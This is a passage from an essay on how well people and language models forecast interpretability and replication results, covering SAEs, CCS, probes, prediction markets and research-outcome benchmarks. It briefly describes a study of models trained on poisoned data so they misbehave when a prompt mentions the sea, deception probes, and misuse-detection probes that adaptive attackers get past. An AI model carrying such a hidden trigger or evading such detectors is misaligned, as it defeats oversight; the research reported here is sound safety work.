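One reader replied that the field could benchmark methods the same way, by building networks with a known mechanism and checking whether a method finds it. Furman liked the idea but noted that researchers can't be sure a normally trained network learned the mechanism they expected, and that a network with a mechanism forced on it may not resemble the ones people care about. The trojans in the saliency-map tests have the second problem, since a pasted emoji is a much cruder cue than most of what a network picks up by itself.

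Practical tasks can partly make up for slow feedback. Subhash and Josh argue that unless a method measurably improves performance on something useful, it isn't clear that anyone is getting better at understanding models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes a similar change in Nanda's team, which gave up ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task can shorten the wait for feedback considerably, but somebody still has to judge whether it is a good proxy, and feedback on that judgment is slow.

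### Ten predictions about one paper

Researchers can also get feedback by writing down their forecasts, which keeps them from misremembering what they expected. On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. He graded them later that month, on the day the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

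| Prediction about the paper | Probability (%) | Happened | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge by eye whether features look coherent | 99 | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80 | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats methods like LoRA | 20 | No | 0.0400 |
| With the SAE in place, the model loses abilities outside the SAE's training data | 20 | No | 0.0400 |
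| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25 | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new bug that those data did not cover | 5 | No | 0.0025 |
| Using the SAE to detect anomalies without examples | 15 | No | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to withstand hostile changes to SAE features | 10 | No | 0.0100 |
| Arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5 | No | 0.0025 |

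The last column adds up to 0.2226, which gives an average, or Brier score, of about 0.022 over the ten predictions. Someone who knew only that three of the ten would come true, and gave each a 30% chance, would have scored 0.21. The three predictions Casper rated above 50% were the only ones that came true.

This is a good score on fairly easy questions. Casper chose the items himself and pointed out that the first three had all appeared in earlier work. A forecaster who knew what SAE papers usually contained could have done about as well by giving 90% to anything earlier papers had done and 10% to anything new. That rule scores 0.01, which is better than Casper's score. The choice of 90% and 10% benefits from hindsight, and with 80% and 20% the rule would score 0.04.

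The grading also involved some judgment. Casper accepted the paper's safety-related features as a demonstration of a useful type of task. If a stricter judge had rejected that item, the Brier score would have been 0.082. One commenter thought the steering experiments should count as a practical success. Casper replied that Anthropic had picked edits that suited the SAE and had not compared them with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

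The bigger limitation is that the predictions concern what a paper would contain. The first item, at 99%, was that people would inspect features by eye. It did not cover whether the features would be coherent in a commercial model, which was the paper's main finding and which some people had doubted. A missing experiment also doesn't show that the method would have failed it, because Anthropic may never have tried. Still, the list separated the items correctly. SAEs could achieve the first three without being better than any other method, while most of the rest required a comparison with another method or a practical result of the kind that later proved hard to get from SAEs.

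### Did the paper fall short?

Casper also used the predictions to grade the paper. It got 1 − p points for everything it did and lost p points for everything it didn't do:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74.

The formula amounts to the number of things the paper did minus the number Casper expected, or 3 − 3.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed and began to suspect that Anthropic's interpretability work was more about looking safe than about practical safety.

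The score can't support that much. If the ten items were independent, the number that happened would have a standard deviation of √(Σ p(1 − p)), or about 1.02, so the paper was only about 0.7 standard deviations below expectation. By Casper's own probabilities, there was a 25% chance that the first three would happen and the other seven wouldn't, and no other combination was more likely. His complaint that the paper lacked baselines is much stronger and doesn't depend on the score.

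The predictions led to a follow-up market on Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, where people bet play money on whether researchers would publicly achieve eight of the ten on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet by 26 May 2025. Since the first three had already happened, this required five of the remaining seven. In April 2025 the price was still 16%, which seems high with about a month to go. Casper's probabilities, again treated as independent, imply a chance of about 0.06% that a single paper would do five of the seven, although a year of work by the whole field offers more opportunities.

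The market attracted 18 traders and resolved to "no" in June. Its creator presumed that the answer was no and waited a few days for objections, without checking the items one by one. The market would also have resolved to "no" if researchers had achieved four of the seven items, which would have been a major success for SAEs, so the result is weak evidence about how much researchers achieved.

### Probabilities for consistency methods

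In their 2023 post on CCS, Farquhar and colleagues put more than 95% on CCS being no direct help to alignment, and 70% on the same being true of the wider family of unsupervised consistency-based methods. The figures came from a poll of five of the paper's six authors. The same people were asked, in effect, about the failed experiment, in which CCS was supposed to pick up mistaken beliefs that a model infers for itself. All but one still put about 90–95% on the idea behind the experiment, and the other put 75%.

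The team gave these probabilities after doing the work, so they are closer to a verdict than to a forecast. Its earlier decision to try to build a deception detector with CCS implied a much more hopeful forecast, which nobody wrote down. That forecast would have been more useful, since it came from experts who were about to put work into the method.

Later work hasn't clearly settled either forecast. The claim about CCS has no deadline, and the post doesn't define "directly helpful". Researchers still publish variants of CCS, but that doesn't make them useful for alignment.

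The 70% forecast is in more doubt because of Internal Coherence Maximization, which is also unsupervised and relies on consistency. On a broad reading of "helpful", the method's success in training a chat assistant counts against Farquhar and colleagues. But their post is about detecting a model's own knowledge, and a good assistant doesn't show that the method has found it, so on that narrower reading the forecast is still open. Because reasonable people can score the forecast differently, it is hard to learn from, and the post would have been more useful with a date and a test. Its list of things that would change the team's minds comes fairly close to a test, and includes a new loss function whose logic gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge.

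### When the sceptics were wrong

Sceptics have been too pessimistic in some forecasts and too optimistic in others, although their record would look very good if it consisted only of Casper's ten predictions and the DeepMind poll.

In February 2023, Casper set two puzzles that he thought would be very difficult. For each, he labelled data with a secret rule and trained a small network on the data, and solvers had to recover the rule with interpretability tools. One network classified handwritten digits, and the other, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two groups. Casper reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months, though he had reservations about the second solution. They explained how the transformer worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it.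 This is plausible because the network was right on only 97% of new examples, so it had learned an approximation of the rule.

In hindsight, Casper seems to have become too optimistic later in 2024. Nanda had opened a market on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether SAEs or a similar method would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. It stood at 63%, which Casper thought was surprisingly low. He also made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and this time each required SAEs to compete with the best alternatives. He put the chance of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour covered by the SAE's training data at 60%, and the chance of each of the others at between 10% and 20%.

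A researcher on DeepMind's interpretability team objected that these forecasts depended on what a team decided to put into one paper. If the team had succeeded at any of the eight, it would probably have published that result separately, so the probabilities, which added up to 165%, should have added up to well under 100%. The researcher recommended forecasts with a fixed date instead.

The evidence over the following months mostly went against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain over baselines in probing, and the DeepMind results of March 2025, which fell short of the team's hopes, contained none of Casper's eight achievements. But the Metaculus question required only one success, and the company Sieve reported that steering with SAE features had beaten the alternatives on a real task in which prompts exceeded 10,000 tokens and models tended to ignore instructions. One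 such win could be enough to make Casper right about the market, even if SAEs lost most other comparisons.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another critic, changed his mind in the same direction. In 2023 he argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He also doubted that researchers could ever list a network's features, partly because friends had tried the idea behind SAEs without success. When he reviewed these claims about a year later, he still thought the first was basically right, but he thought he had been too confident about the second. He still had a long list of objections. Within months, the practical tests had supported his original scepticism more than his update.

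Both critics became more positive about SAEs shortly before the strongest evidence against the method appeared. Their change of view was reasonable, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature was a real and surprising result. So their scepticism in 2023 doesn't show that they foresaw how SAEs would look in 2025.

### Hopes without numbers

Optimists have seldom given probabilities, so their forecasts are harder to score. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Chris Olah of Anthropic told *The New York Times* that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he wrote that superposition was the problem that had worried him most a year earlier. SAEs were supposed to have dealt with it, but their later record makes that doubtful. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, though,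 it may never have been a roadblock, in which case Olah was right that the field could get past it but wrong about the reason.

Other hopes cannot be judged yet. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected interpretability to provide something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Nanda told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he no longer hoped researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection. That is a forecast of sorts, but no particular result would prove it wrong.

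In December 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability, and by July 2023 the list showed existing work on 12 of them. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) invited bets on how far that share would rise. In September 2024 the market price was 23%, or 46 problems. The final count was 29, and the market resolved at 14%. The eight traders were too optimistic, but perhaps only about how much work would be recorded, because a problem counted only if somebody had entered the work in a shared document.

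A much larger market, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern...*, is based on a sceptical claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI. He asserted that by the end of 2026 nobody would have found anything inside a language model that was new to the science of 2006. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower would not count, because programmers could already represent such facts in 2006. He wanted an insight into abilities that older programs lacked, such as talking like a person. The market had 799 traders and a price of 20% in November 2025, and it closes at the end of December 2026. Yudkowsky decides the outcome himself and sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest.

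Even a perfect forecast on that question would be a poor guide to where to invest. A market about fully understanding a model by 2028 prompted a similar argument. Its creator wanted to know whether people believed in the research direction. One commenter expected the market to resolve no but still wanted the work to continue, because a rigorous study of small networks could test the assumptions behind methods like SAEs.

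An investor needs forecasts about particular methods, but those have attracted the least interest. For example, Manifold's market *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?*, on whether features would stay as interpretable under a newer SAE training recipe, had two traders and a price of 50%.

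## How accurately experts, markets and language models predict results

Forecasts about interpretability are too few and too loosely worded to show how well researchers can predict results. Psychology and economics have much better data. Since 2012, researchers there have repeatedly asked colleagues which published findings would replicate, then run the replications. In the closest work in AI, people and language models predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks.

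### Betting on replications

In these projects, a team repeats a published experiment on new participants, usually with a larger sample. The replication normally counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) proposed prediction markets as a cheaper way to identify doubtful findings. They ran markets on 44 psychology findings in two rounds, which had 47 and 45 participants according to Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021). Participants first estimated each finding's probability of replicating in a survey. They then received tokens to trade contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. The organisers exchanged the tokens for money at the end. Someone who thinks a finding has an 80% chance of replicating should buy at any price below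 0.80, which pushes the price up, so the final price is a rough group forecast.

With so few traders, a buyer may not find a seller, so a program took the other side of every trade. It set the price at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q₁ − q₀)/b)),

where q₁ and q₀ are the numbers of contracts it has sold for and against replication, and b controls how slowly the price moves. The price starts at 0.50. If b is 100, selling 85 more contracts for replication than against it raises the price to 0.70.

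Three later projects used much the same procedure. One of them, *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018), covered 21 experiments from those two journals. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined all four projects and counted a forecast as correct if it was at least 0.50 for a finding that replicated, or below 0.50 for one that failed.

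| Replication project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Experiments in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| All four | 103 | 50 | 75 | 68 |

The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy varied a lot between projects. In economics, predicting that every finding would replicate would have been as accurate as the market and the survey. The forecasts were most accurate for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, at 86%. This may be partly because those replications could detect effects half as large as the originals, so fewer of them would have failed by chance.

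Traders were too optimistic overall. The average final price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. This made low prices more informative than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, compared with 25 of the 72 that traders expected to replicate. About 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour of trading.

### One number that does as well as a market

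The best-documented warning sign is the p-value of the original result. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with p ≤ 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value. Those percentages imply that 34 of 46 findings replicated in the first group and 16 of 57 in the second. A rule that backed only the first group would therefore have been right about

34 + (57 − 16) = 75

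of the 103 findings, exactly as many as the markets. The threshold came from an earlier proposal to tighten statistical standards, so nobody had tuned it to these data.

Trading also didn't improve accuracy for preprints about COVID-19. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organisers set each market's opening price from the original p-value. The opening prices classified 76% of the claims correctly and the final prices 69%, a small difference. Experience didn't clearly help either. In structured group discussions for the same project, beginners classified 69% of claims correctly and more experienced participants 61%, but their average accuracy did not differ significantly.

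People with no training in the field can also do better than guessing. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate, and were right about 59% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 67% when the researchers told them how strong the original evidence was. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on features of the original studies. Studies with small samples, small effects or claims about how two variables interact were less likely to replicate.

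Much of the skill in predicting replication thus seems to be noticing weak evidence, which requires little of the deep knowledge that research taste is supposed to provide. Still, the forecasts are accurate enough to help decide which results to check. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two random ones from the middle. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12, so dismissing the whole bottom group would have been wrong in a third of cases.

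Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) obtained weaker results in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers, though the survey correlation could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting it.

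### People and machines in the SCORE programme

The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its teams tried to replicate claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49% of the papers replicated by the usual criterion, and that the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Replication rates did not clearly differ between disciplines or years of publication, so neither would have helped a forecaster much. The rate varied more with the definition of success, from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions the researchers tried.

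Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. One used surveys and markets, and the other had small groups discuss each claim, then combined the members' individual estimates with a formula. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 replications. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but these use the measure on which each method scored highest. With only 37 outcomes, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

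AI systems predicted replication less accurately than the human experts did. Three teams built systems to imitate the experts' judgments, using methods such as artificial markets in which programs trade with one another. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that the systems matched the overall spread of the experts' judgments fairly well but could not predict which claims would replicate.

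The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest in three rounds. Teams received data from past replications and gave each new claim a probability of replicating. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. All 15 teams in the second round had at least one model that beat 0.25, but only 8 of 15 did in the third.

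The drop is easier to understand if the Brier score is split into three parts:

Brier score = r(1 − r) − resolution + calibration error,

where r is the share of claims that replicate. Resolution is high when a team gives clearly different probabilities to claims that replicate and claims that don't. Calibration error is high when, for example, far fewer than 90% of the claims with a forecast of 90% replicate.

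The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* shows that the models still had useful resolution in the last round. Among the claims they rated most highly, 61% replicated, compared with 29% among those they rated lowest. But many of the high forecasts were too confident. A team that gives 90% to a group of claims of which 61% replicate gets a score of

0.61 × 0.1² + 0.39 × 0.9² ≈ 0.32

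on that group, which is worse than always answering 50%.

The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, while those in the third came from studies of health behaviour, which replicated less often. The teams may have learned the earlier replication rate and applied it to the third round. This explanation is tentative because the third round had only 41 claims, but deception probes and SAE features also lost accuracy when the data changed.

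### Which of two ideas will work better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. They used 1,585 pairs for testing and another 6,000 for training.

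Their best system was a version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on the training pairs and gave summaries of relevant earlier papers. It chose correctly on 77% of the test pairs. Each test pair included at least one method published after the model's training data ended, to reduce the chance that the model had seen the answer. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models of the time did about as poorly.

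The untrained models may have had some ability to predict which idea in a pair would win, but been easily swayed by the order of the ideas. Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. However, the models judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. Independent random guesses would score 25% under this rule. A model that gave consistent answers on 70% of the pairs and scored 51.9% overall would have been right on 74% of those pairs.

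The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, and compared them with the fine-tuned system on 45 pairs. The majority vote of each topic's five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best experts on each topic scored 60.0%, but this figure is biased upward because the researchers chose them by their scores on the same pairs.

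The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and most had published on their topic, so their score of 22 out of 45 is good evidence that the task is hard for people. But the sample is too small to show that their judgment is worthless. A panel that could pick the winner 60% of the time in the long run would average 27 out of 45, and 22 is only about 1.5 standard errors below that.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial cues, much as the distractor tests did for CCS. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not mislead the system. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other cues, such as more advanced mathematics or a narrower application. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser, so it seems to rely partly on such cues.

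The most realistic test used unpublished ideas, some of them written by AI. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always guessing the same outcome could also be right more than half the time if wins and losses were unbalanced. The result is promising, but it is much weaker evidence than the 77% accuracy on published ideas.

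### Why experts can be good at one task and poor at the other

Experts predicted about seven in ten replications correctly but were no better than chance at comparing ideas. These results are compatible because the forecasters had different information. People predicting a replication can see the original study's p-value and sample size. Wen and colleagues deliberately withheld the corresponding evidence from people comparing ideas, because a results table would reveal the answer.

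The causes of failure also differ. Small samples and a preference for publishing positive results affect many kinds of psychology experiment in the same way, so one rule of thumb helps predict many of the results. But whether one jailbreak works better than another may depend on details of the model, the prompts and the benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair were also good enough to appear in a conference paper, which removes many of the easy cases.

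New experiments seem harder to predict, even within social science. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) set up another group of markets where researchers bet on new experiments testing established theories. Neither the markets nor surveys predicted the outcomes well.

The right comparison for an interpretability method therefore depends on the stage of the work. Someone choosing between two untested ideas faces the same task as Wen and colleagues' experts, while someone reading the first CCS paper in December 2022, with its tables of baselines, was closer to a replication forecaster.

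### Good proposals and good results

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how reviewers' ratings of research ideas change after the ideas are carried out. In earlier research, reviewers had rated ideas written by a language model as more novel than those of human experts. Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers then scored the completed projects. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell more for the AI-written ideas than for the human ones, and the AI-written ideas lost their initial advantage.

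Language models tend to overrate research proposals too. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Under ordinary prompting, 12 leading models often rated unsound proposals as sound. The labels come from reviewers rather than experiments, so a model could disagree with a reviewer and be right. But the errors consistently favoured the proposals, which is a reason not to treat a chatbot's praise for a method as a forecast.

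Training on outcomes seems to help more than using a larger model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned small models on a large set of paired ideas with results from public leaderboards, and they did as well as leading models or better. The experiments cover only language processing, and they don't show that researchers who follow the models' rankings would choose better projects.

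### Recognising the real abstract

Language models averaged 81.4% on BrainBench, a neuroscience test by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, compared with 63.4% for neuroscientists. Each item has two versions of a published abstract with the same background and methods. One has altered results, and the task is to pick the original.

Wen and colleagues object that choosing between two given outcomes is much easier than forecasting, and note that even a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters scored above 80%. The forecaster doesn't have to think of possible outcomes. One of the two may also fit the wording of the rest of the abstract better, and language models are well suited to detecting this. Choosing correctly still requires some knowledge of which findings are typical in neuroscience, which can help a researcher plan an experiment.

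BrainBench tests whether someone can predict what a paper reported, not whether the result holds up. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, later withdrew their strongest claim about Guided Backprop. A test like BrainBench would give a model a point for choosing the original claim but not for choosing the corrected one. Forecasters who have learned to reproduce a field's published results will also have learned the mistakes that are common in them.

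### Guessing the next experiment

A 2026 test comes closer to measuring the skill that would have exposed weak interpretability results, which is thinking of the right check. Seven language models were shown only the main finding of each of four recent AI safety papers and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged whether the proposals matched the experiments the researchers had run. The models did not have to predict the experiments' results.

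Results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments for one paper, 10 of 12 for another and 7 of 9 for a third, but only 2 of 7 for the last. The last paper studied models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes, which behaved well on ordinary questions but badly when the prompt mentioned the sea. Five of its hidden experiments involved one training technique meant to prevent bad behaviour, which none of the models being tested connected with the finding. Their other suggestions were often reasonable, such as reversing the recipes, so that the fish was safe and everything else poisonous, to check whether fish had any special role.

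Newer or larger models had no clear advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Claude Fable 5 on all four papers when both made 64 proposals. But each score averages only four runs, which varied a lot.

A researcher working on a similar benchmark noticed that the original post listed two models as remembering a paper too recent to have been in their training data. The creators acknowledged using the wrong dates and ran another memory check. The researcher didn't think memorisation had affected the results, and was more concerned that there were few papers and runs and that the prompts might not have brought out the models' full ability. The researcher added that a good paper can often continue in several directions, so a model may propose an excellent experiment and get no credit. A fairer test would include only experiments that a claim needs, such as comparing a probe's results with those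 from an untrained network.

### From psychology to interpretability

No comparable study of forecasts about interpretability seems to exist. Wen and colleagues filtered out papers about "understanding" before building their test, so their results don't measure how accurately interpretability findings can be forecast. Their system might help predict whether steering or prompting will score higher on AxBench, since the answer is numerical, but it hasn't been trained on questions such as whether a direction in a model's activations represents truth.

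The p-value, the best single clue to replication in psychology, is also likely to be less useful for interpretability. It helps identify results that may be noise, but many of the disappointing interpretability results were not noisy. A steering vector's average effect can be highly significant even when the vector shifts the model's output in the wrong direction on many prompts. The early probes were accurate, but the explanation for their accuracy failed, and to predict that, a forecaster would have needed to ask how probes would score on an untrained network.

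Another obstacle is that nobody knows what share of interpretability results hold up. In the four pooled projects, the markets favoured 47 of the 50 findings that replicated (94%) and 25 of the 53 that failed (47%). If traders judged interpretability methods equally well, but only 20 of every 100 methods held up, they would favour about 19 of the good methods and 38 of the bad ones. A favoured method would then have only a one in three chance of holding up, compared with about two in three for a favoured finding in psychology.

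The procedure could transfer easily to interpretability. Organisers of a replication track, such as the one at BlackboxNLP, could publish the claims and the criteria for success in advance and collect probabilities before anyone runs the experiments. A survey would probably be enough, since surveys were nearly as accurate as markets in psychology and don't need active traders. The criteria would need more care than in psychology. For the rhyme-planning study, the claims "the graph has a spike" and "the model plans its rhymes" would have needed separate forecasts.

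## Which checks would have warned in time, and what they are worth

Nobody has a good enough record of forecasting interpretability results to rely on, but someone deciding whether to invest in a method can also test it. For each of the five methods, the table gives the check that did most to expose its weakness. The estimates of what each check requires are rough and assume you already have the network, the data and, in the last row, a trained SAE.

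| Method | First result | Check | Did the check exist then? | Rough cost | Who first ran it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 2014 | Randomised network | Yes | Seconds | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 (4 years later) |
| Probes | 2016 | Untrained network | Yes | Minutes | Conneau and colleagues, 2018 (2 years later) |
| CCS | 2022 | Distractor test | In outline | Hours | Farquhar and colleagues, 2023 (1 year later) |
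| Steering vectors | 2023 | Effect on each prompt | Yes | A day | Tan and colleagues, 2024 (about 1 year later) |
| SAEs | 2023 | Strong ordinary probes | Yes | Days | Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 (under 2 years later) |

The computing time these checks need doesn't explain the delays. The slowest step is training an SAE, if nobody has done so yet. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card for each of theirs, so their three partly random baselines would add about a day and a half at a single setting, which is very little compared with a year of research.

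A lack of data doesn't explain all of them either. For probes, CCS and steering, the inventors or early users had revealing numbers almost from the start.

The table makes the choice of check look easier than it was. A sceptic in 2014 could have thought of dozens of tests for Guided Backprop and had no way of knowing which would matter. Running several standard checks on every new method avoids this problem, but only if the checks reveal different kinds of failure.

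### Which failures each check can reveal

Running a method on a randomised network as well as the trained one shows whether its results depend on what the network learned. This check exposed results that didn't for saliency maps, probes and the interpretability scores of SAE features. It would probably have missed the problem with steering vectors, because no vector is likely to make a random network write about a chosen topic, such as weddings.

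Comparing a method with a strong, simple baseline can show that it works but adds little. Comparisons with ordinary probes showed this for SAEs, as did comparisons with PCA for CCS and with plain prompting for steering. A distractor test can show that a method's criterion also fits things other than the intended one. Plotting the effect on each input shows variation that an average hides, and intervening on the activations shows whether the network uses the information that a probe can read.

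*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other ways to make a comparison network besides randomising all the weights: randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. A probe that does equally well on an early checkpoint isn't detecting anything the network learned later. Some of these comparisons need only one run of the network, and 20 random copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

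None of the checks in the table deals properly with non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues divide this problem in two. Probes, saliency maps and SAEs mostly suffer from underspecification, where too many explanations fit the recorded data. Allowing fewer explanations helps. Methods that knock out parts of a network mostly suffer from overdetermination, where several pathways could each produce the behaviour alone, as in the toy network with two copies of its input. The remedy for overdetermination is to vary the interventions more.

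A method that passes the randomised-network test may also fail to find a problem its user doesn't already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared explanations from these classifiers with explanations from a normal network, using images without the shortcut, because an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut may have only such images. The explanations gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong. The methods tested included plain gradients, which had passed the 2018 test.

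They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation helped people notice that the classifier relied on a shortcut. With the warning, one kind helped, but only when the shortcut was visible. That method measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, so the user has to think of the concept first.

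Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because even a perfect saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations on unknown shortcuts and argues that some explanations may be effective after all.

Other failures would not show up in any test on today's networks. No experiment on Chinchilla could have shown whether CCS would distinguish a future model's beliefs from those of humans. A result can also pass every check on one network but fail to carry over to another, as Trott found for the location of attention heads.

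### Checks that sound the alarm too easily

A check can also put people off a method that works, as may have happened with Guided Backprop. Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to tell whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit had been cut off. On this task, Guided Backprop's maps for the trained network looked quite different from those for a random one, so it passed the test it had failed in 2018. It also beat plain gradients in the occlusion test that Binder and colleagues ran.

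This weakens the case against Guided Backprop but adds little support for it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the randomised-network test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backprop. The test more clearly gave a false alarm for Integrated Gradients on images, which failed only when researchers ignored the positive and negative signs in its maps.

Probes are the best example of the harm a false alarm could have done. Someone who gave up on them in 2020, after the studies of control tasks and unused information, would have missed their most successful application, the misuse detectors in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% or so of cases to the language model reduced errors further, although the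 error bars were wide. The probes still did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

The checks on probes were correct, but they tested claims about what a network had learned, and a detector can work even if those claims are false. Before dropping a method that fails a check, it is worth writing down which claim failed and whether the planned use depends on it. For a misuse detector, the relevant checks are accuracy on new kinds of data and comparison with a prompted language model.

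### A sample of disappointments

These five methods are well known partly because they disappointed people, which makes them a poor sample for judging the checks. A check that failed every method, good or bad, would have flagged all five. Researchers would have to run each check on methods that held up to find out how often it raises a false alarm.

We also can't tell from this sample how often the checks miss a bad method, because the table includes only checks that found something. Even if someone had chosen one check in advance and it had caught all five bad methods, the evidence would be weak. A check that misses a share q of bad methods catches five in a row with probability (1 − q)⁵, which is still 5% when q is 0.45, so a check that caught all five could still miss almost half of bad methods.

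Including successes would help. One candidate is induction heads, which appear in many models. Trott suggests that they generalise because their function directly helps a model predict text. Researchers also didn't define that function in terms of a human concept such as truth or harm. This might justify a higher forecast for similar findings, but it comes from one success explained afterwards, so it has the same weakness as lessons drawn from five failures.

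To estimate properly how well these checks work, researchers would need to choose a set of methods before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as every new method at one conference. They would run the same checks on all of them and see a few years later which methods people still relied on. Nobody seems to have done this for interpretability, so any calculation about these checks uses guessed error rates.

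### What a check is worth

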